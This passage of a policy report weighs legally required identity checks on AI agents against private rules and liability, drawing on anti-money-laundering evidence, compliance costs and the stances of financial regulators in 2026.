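The sham lamp company could pass an ordinary identity check, and no platform can generally confirm whose interest an agent serves. A law that told platforms to admit only acceptable agents would therefore require something they cannot do. Banking law avoids this problem by requiring banks to carry out checks, without making it an offense just because a customer turns out to be a criminal.

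Firms may also neglect identity checks. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Global Shell Games*, posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that register companies in 182 countries. International standards call for these firms to identify their clients. The firms did not ask for proper identification in almost half of their replies, and asked for none at all in 22%. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States, where the law did not require it at the time.

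At that rate, someone who received ten replies would have a 92% chance of finding at least one firm that asked for nothing (1 − 0.78^10). An agent could write to every server company in the world in an afternoon. A legal duty to check agents would therefore achieve little unless regulators test whether platforms comply, perhaps by posing as customers.

Evasion also costs less for some crimes than for others. Suppose a borrowed identity costs $500 and lasts a week before the platform bans it. An operation with twenty servers in twenty accounts would spend about $520,000 a year on identities, adding 12% to its rent. A single break-in that costs $168 in model use would need one borrowed identity, which would about quadruple the cost to $668, but the attack would still be cheap. Supporters can reply that each new identity is another chance to get caught, particularly if the person who lent it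 talks to the police.

### What customer checks have achieved in finance

The usual measure of success in finance is the share of criminal money that the authorities seize. A 2011 study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that about $1.6 trillion was available for laundering in 2009, and that the authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2% of the criminal money that went through the financial system. The study combined earlier estimates of criminal income with countries' patchy records of seizures.

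Europol, the EU's police agency, surveyed national asset-recovery offices for *Does crime still pay?* (2016). It found that EU countries froze about 2.2% of estimated criminal profits between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. The share frozen is about ten times the UN figure. The two studies cover different places and kinds of money, but the gap also shows how rough such estimates are, since nobody can observe criminal income directly.

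Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, calculated that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what they recover.

This is good evidence that the rules recover little money, but weaker evidence that they achieve little. If the checks deterred half of criminals' business and the police seized 1% of the proceeds from the rest, the seizure rate would still be 1%. The figures also leave out cases in which bank records helped to convict someone but no money was recovered.

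There is some evidence that the rules change criminals' behaviour. *Drug Money and Bank Lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2020) examines stricter checks that Colombia introduced in 2008. Bank deposits fell in areas with heavy drug trafficking, which suggests that the checks drove some drug money out of the banks. The study does not show whether trafficking fell. As a side effect, banks that lost deposits lent less elsewhere, and small firms that depended on those banks cut investment and jobs.

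Seizure rates are an even worse guide to what agent checks would achieve. Years of checks that recovered nothing could be justified if they stopped one hacking campaign, and a system that caught thousands of small frauds might still miss a much more serious attack.

### What a duty would cost

LexisNexis Risk Solutions put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023, based on scaled-up answers from a survey it commissioned of about 1,200 managers. The managers may not have separated the cost of the legal duty from the cost of work their firms would do anyway to prevent fraud. LexisNexis also benefits from a large estimate, because it sells software meant to make compliance cheaper.

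In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, reported that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost the 11 banks it studied in detail between 0.4% and 2.4% of their operating expenses. Small banks generally paid proportionally more. Customer checks accounted for about 29% of the compliance costs. These figures are more trustworthy than a survey's, but 11 banks are too few to represent thousands of others.

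AI may make checks cheaper. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes using agents to run KYC checks for a consumer credit product. The work had taken several days by hand, and the agents finished about four in five cases the same day. But the system kept using an outdated policy, so it required extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. An internal audit found the error, which security testing had missed.

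The cost of requiring agent checks by law would depend heavily on how many deployers the law covered. Suppose two million businesses use agents, each check costs $50 a year, and 1% of honest businesses fail by mistake and lose $5,000 each. The checks would cost $100 million a year and the mistakes another $100 million. If a serious attack costs its victims $50 million, the requirement would have to prevent four attacks a year to break even.

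Now suppose 1.9 million of the businesses get only a $10 check that turns nobody away, and the other 100,000 get the full check. The total falls to $29 million, and preventing one attack a year would offset it. This is a good argument for thresholds, but nobody has measured how many attacks agent checks would prevent, so it is still unproven that the benefits exceed the burden.

### People and small firms that lose accounts

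In 2024, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee reported that eight large banks had closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of their business accounts. The reasons included suspected crime and customers' failure to supply information. The banks attributed a little over 4,000 closures to their "risk appetite", meaning they did not want that kind of customer. KYC checks therefore account for only some of the closures, but it is hard to tell how many, partly because banks are often not allowed to explain a closure that follows a suspicion of crime.

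Others never get an account. In the World Bank's 2017 Global Findex survey, about a fifth of adults without one gave a lack of documents as a reason. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), counts around 900,000 people in Britain without a bank account. Missing documents are only one possible cause, but requiring everyone to prove their identity again for an agent would add to the problem. Privacy-preserving credentials would help people who don't want to give their name to every shop, but not people who lack the documents to get one.

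Agent checks could also create new reasons to refuse someone service. A person whose disability makes a bank's website hard to use might rely on an agent for every payment, and could struggle to make payments if the bank rejected the agent. A small firm could have its account frozen because the supplier of its agent software released a faulty update.

Legally required checks could be harder for open-source developers to meet. Suppose a law let banks accept only certified agent software, and certification cost $20,000 a release. A company with 10,000 customers could recover this by charging each of them $2, but a volunteer who gives the software away has no customers to charge. Anyone who changed one line of the code would also have an uncertified version. And the volunteer has no list of users to check.

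A better law would require the platform to check agents and hold the deployer responsible for the software. Uncertified agents could still make payments up to a low daily limit for each verified deployer. A bank that refused an agent would have to give a reason and let a person review the decision.

### Where the agents would go instead

If banks and large cloud providers check agents strictly, some deployers will move to cryptocurrency, small server companies or other countries. China's ban on Bitcoin mining in 2021 shows how quickly computing can move. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the US share of the world's mining power rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August. By January 2022, about a fifth of the world's mining power was apparently back in China, much of it hidden. Agents can move more easily than the miners, who had to ship machines across the world,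 because an agent only has to copy its files to another rented server.

Moving to a seller that doesn't check its customers still has drawbacks for an offender. Such sellers may have few advanced chips, or may take the money and provide nothing. But when an offender moves, investigators also lose a customer record and a company that responds to their inquiries. It would be worse if many honest deployers also left to avoid tedious checks, because criminals would then be harder to pick out among them on the new platforms.

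Governments have reduced this problem in banking by pressuring one another. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that being placed on the list reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. No international body does this for cloud companies or model providers, so customers could avoid a national duty on them by going abroad more easily than they can avoid a duty on banks.

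### Private rules or liability instead

Payment networks and model providers could set the rules themselves through their contracts. Or lawmakers could let platforms choose their own checks but make them pay for harm done by an agent they had not verified.

| Approach | Who decides which checks to run | Main weakness | Who gains market power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Legislators and regulators | Slow to change, and hard to enforce abroad | Large platforms that can spread the cost, and companies that sell verification |
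| Private rules | Payment networks, cloud companies and model providers | Little protection for strangers | The companies that write the rules |
| Liability | Each platform, under pressure from courts and insurers | Some platforms cannot pay, and some harm is hard to trace | Platforms and insurers that can absorb large losses |

Private rules can work across borders without a treaty. Card networks have required shops to follow a common security standard since 2004. They can impose fines through the banks that process payments for shops that don't comply. Visa could change its requirements for agents in months, while the US cloud identity rule has been unfinished since 2024. But a network mainly wants to prevent losses to itself and its members, and a hacking agent that pays its server bills on time causes them none.

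The companies that write the rules can also use them against competitors. A network could refuse to recognise credentials from a rival's agents, much as Amazon has kept other companies' shopping agents out of its store. Mills warns that a company that controls the AI application people use to manage their money may influence which products they see. If that company could also decide which agents count as trustworthy, banks and shops would depend on it even more.

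An advantage of liability is that platforms can look for the cheapest check that works. Suppose an agent could do $10 million of harm, and a $50 check cuts the chance of this from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. The check saves the platform $90 in expected damages, so it is worth running. But if the platform would go bankrupt after paying $1 million, the check saves it only $9, and the platform will probably skip it. Requiring platforms to carry insurance would help, though insurers have little experience to base prices on.

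Liability for accepting an unverified agent also relies on the platform being able to tell that the customer was an agent. Courts could excuse platforms that did not know, but that would give platforms a reason not to check. Without that excuse, cautious platforms might turn away any customer whose behaviour seemed slightly mechanical.

Payment firms are already worried about how much agents could cost them. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, warns that their total exposure could be significant because agents can authorise many payments very quickly. It suggests that payment firms sign contracts to share the risk with agents' developers. A large AI company could afford to share it, but small developers might not find a bank willing to deal with them.

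For customers who rent many AI chips or want a model's safeguards relaxed, a narrow legal duty to check them seems better than relying on private rules or liability. The harm from misuse would fall on people who have no contract with the platform, and could exceed what the platform could pay. Shopping agents mostly put their own users, shops and banks at risk, and contracts and consumer law already divide losses among them. Private rules and liability are probably enough for these agents, on top of banks' existing KYC duties.

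### Where regulators stand

As of early December 2026, none of the main financial regulators or standard-setters in the UK, the US or the EU appears to require separate checks on customers' agents. The FATF and the Financial Stability Board do not appear to have called for such a requirement either. Ordinary KYC law still applies to the person or company behind the agent.

The UK has come closest to new rules for agents. In March, the FCA, which regulates Britain's financial firms, promised to consider whether agents' payments need new rules, Payment Expert (2026) reported. The promise was notable because the FCA tells firms that, in general, it does not plan extra regulations for AI. The previous November, the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2025), had argued against introducing new rules prematurely.

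In July, Mills recommended that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for agents. An agent acting for a consumer would need valid instructions, a link to an identity, and a mandate that a firm could verify and the consumer could revoke. Mills wanted to build this on existing rules and preferred to develop the standards through Open Finance, a programme for sharing customers' financial data between firms. Mills acknowledged that Open Finance may develop more slowly than agents. The framework would also need better digital identity for people and businesses, which is outside the FCA's remit.

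The FCA took up the idea in October in a speech by its data chief, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). The FCA's framework is still only planned, so it places no duty on anyone yet. It would cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

The FCA's guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), followed on 24 November. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a wallet it controls. As reported, these expectations cover identity and mandates but do not include testing customers'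 agents for tampering. A bank that ignored the expectations might break an existing rule, such as the duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm to consumers.

The guidance may affect developers more than banks. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, explains that a company may need a licence once its agent starts moving money or arranging loans, even if it calls itself a technology provider. A developer that needed a payment licence would usually have to run its own KYC checks. It would then be a platform as well as a developer, and small developers might stop offering payments to avoid the cost.

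The Bank of England has also raised the possibility of rules designed for autonomous agents and the need for "kill switches", according to the law firm Burges Salmon. An official quoted by another firm, Pinsent Masons, doubted that a human could realistically approve everything agents do.

In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which brings together the financial authorities of the major economies, proposed a menu of 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI. One idea was to adapt staff controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees", according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). That would help a bank supervise its own agents, but not decide whether to accept the lamp maker's agent. The practices are voluntary, and the FSB said in a July presentation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence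 (AI)* (2026), that it did not intend to set an international standard. The banks' lobby group GFMA (2026) still asked it to ensure that the practices did not become prescriptive rules.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify software agents and control what they may do. NIST also started a wider initiative that month on standards for agents. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but lawmakers could later refer to them in a law instead of writing their own.

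In April, US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing models but left out agentic AI because it was "novel and rapidly evolving", as Guda and colleagues point out. For agentic AI, banks must rely on their general risk management. The guidance concerns models that banks use themselves, so including agents would not have created a check on customers' agents. FinCEN does not appear to have issued a rule for customers' agents.

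The EU's AI Act calls for stronger human oversight of high-risk systems as they become more autonomous. That duty falls on the companies that supply or use the systems, and does not require banks to check the agents their customers send. Under the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, the customer is still the person or company, not the agent.

The FATF's standards also apply to customers and the people behind them, and do not require a separate check for agents. Changing those standards would have the widest effect on banks, because countries that ignored the change would risk joining the grey list. The standards would still not cover cloud companies and model providers.
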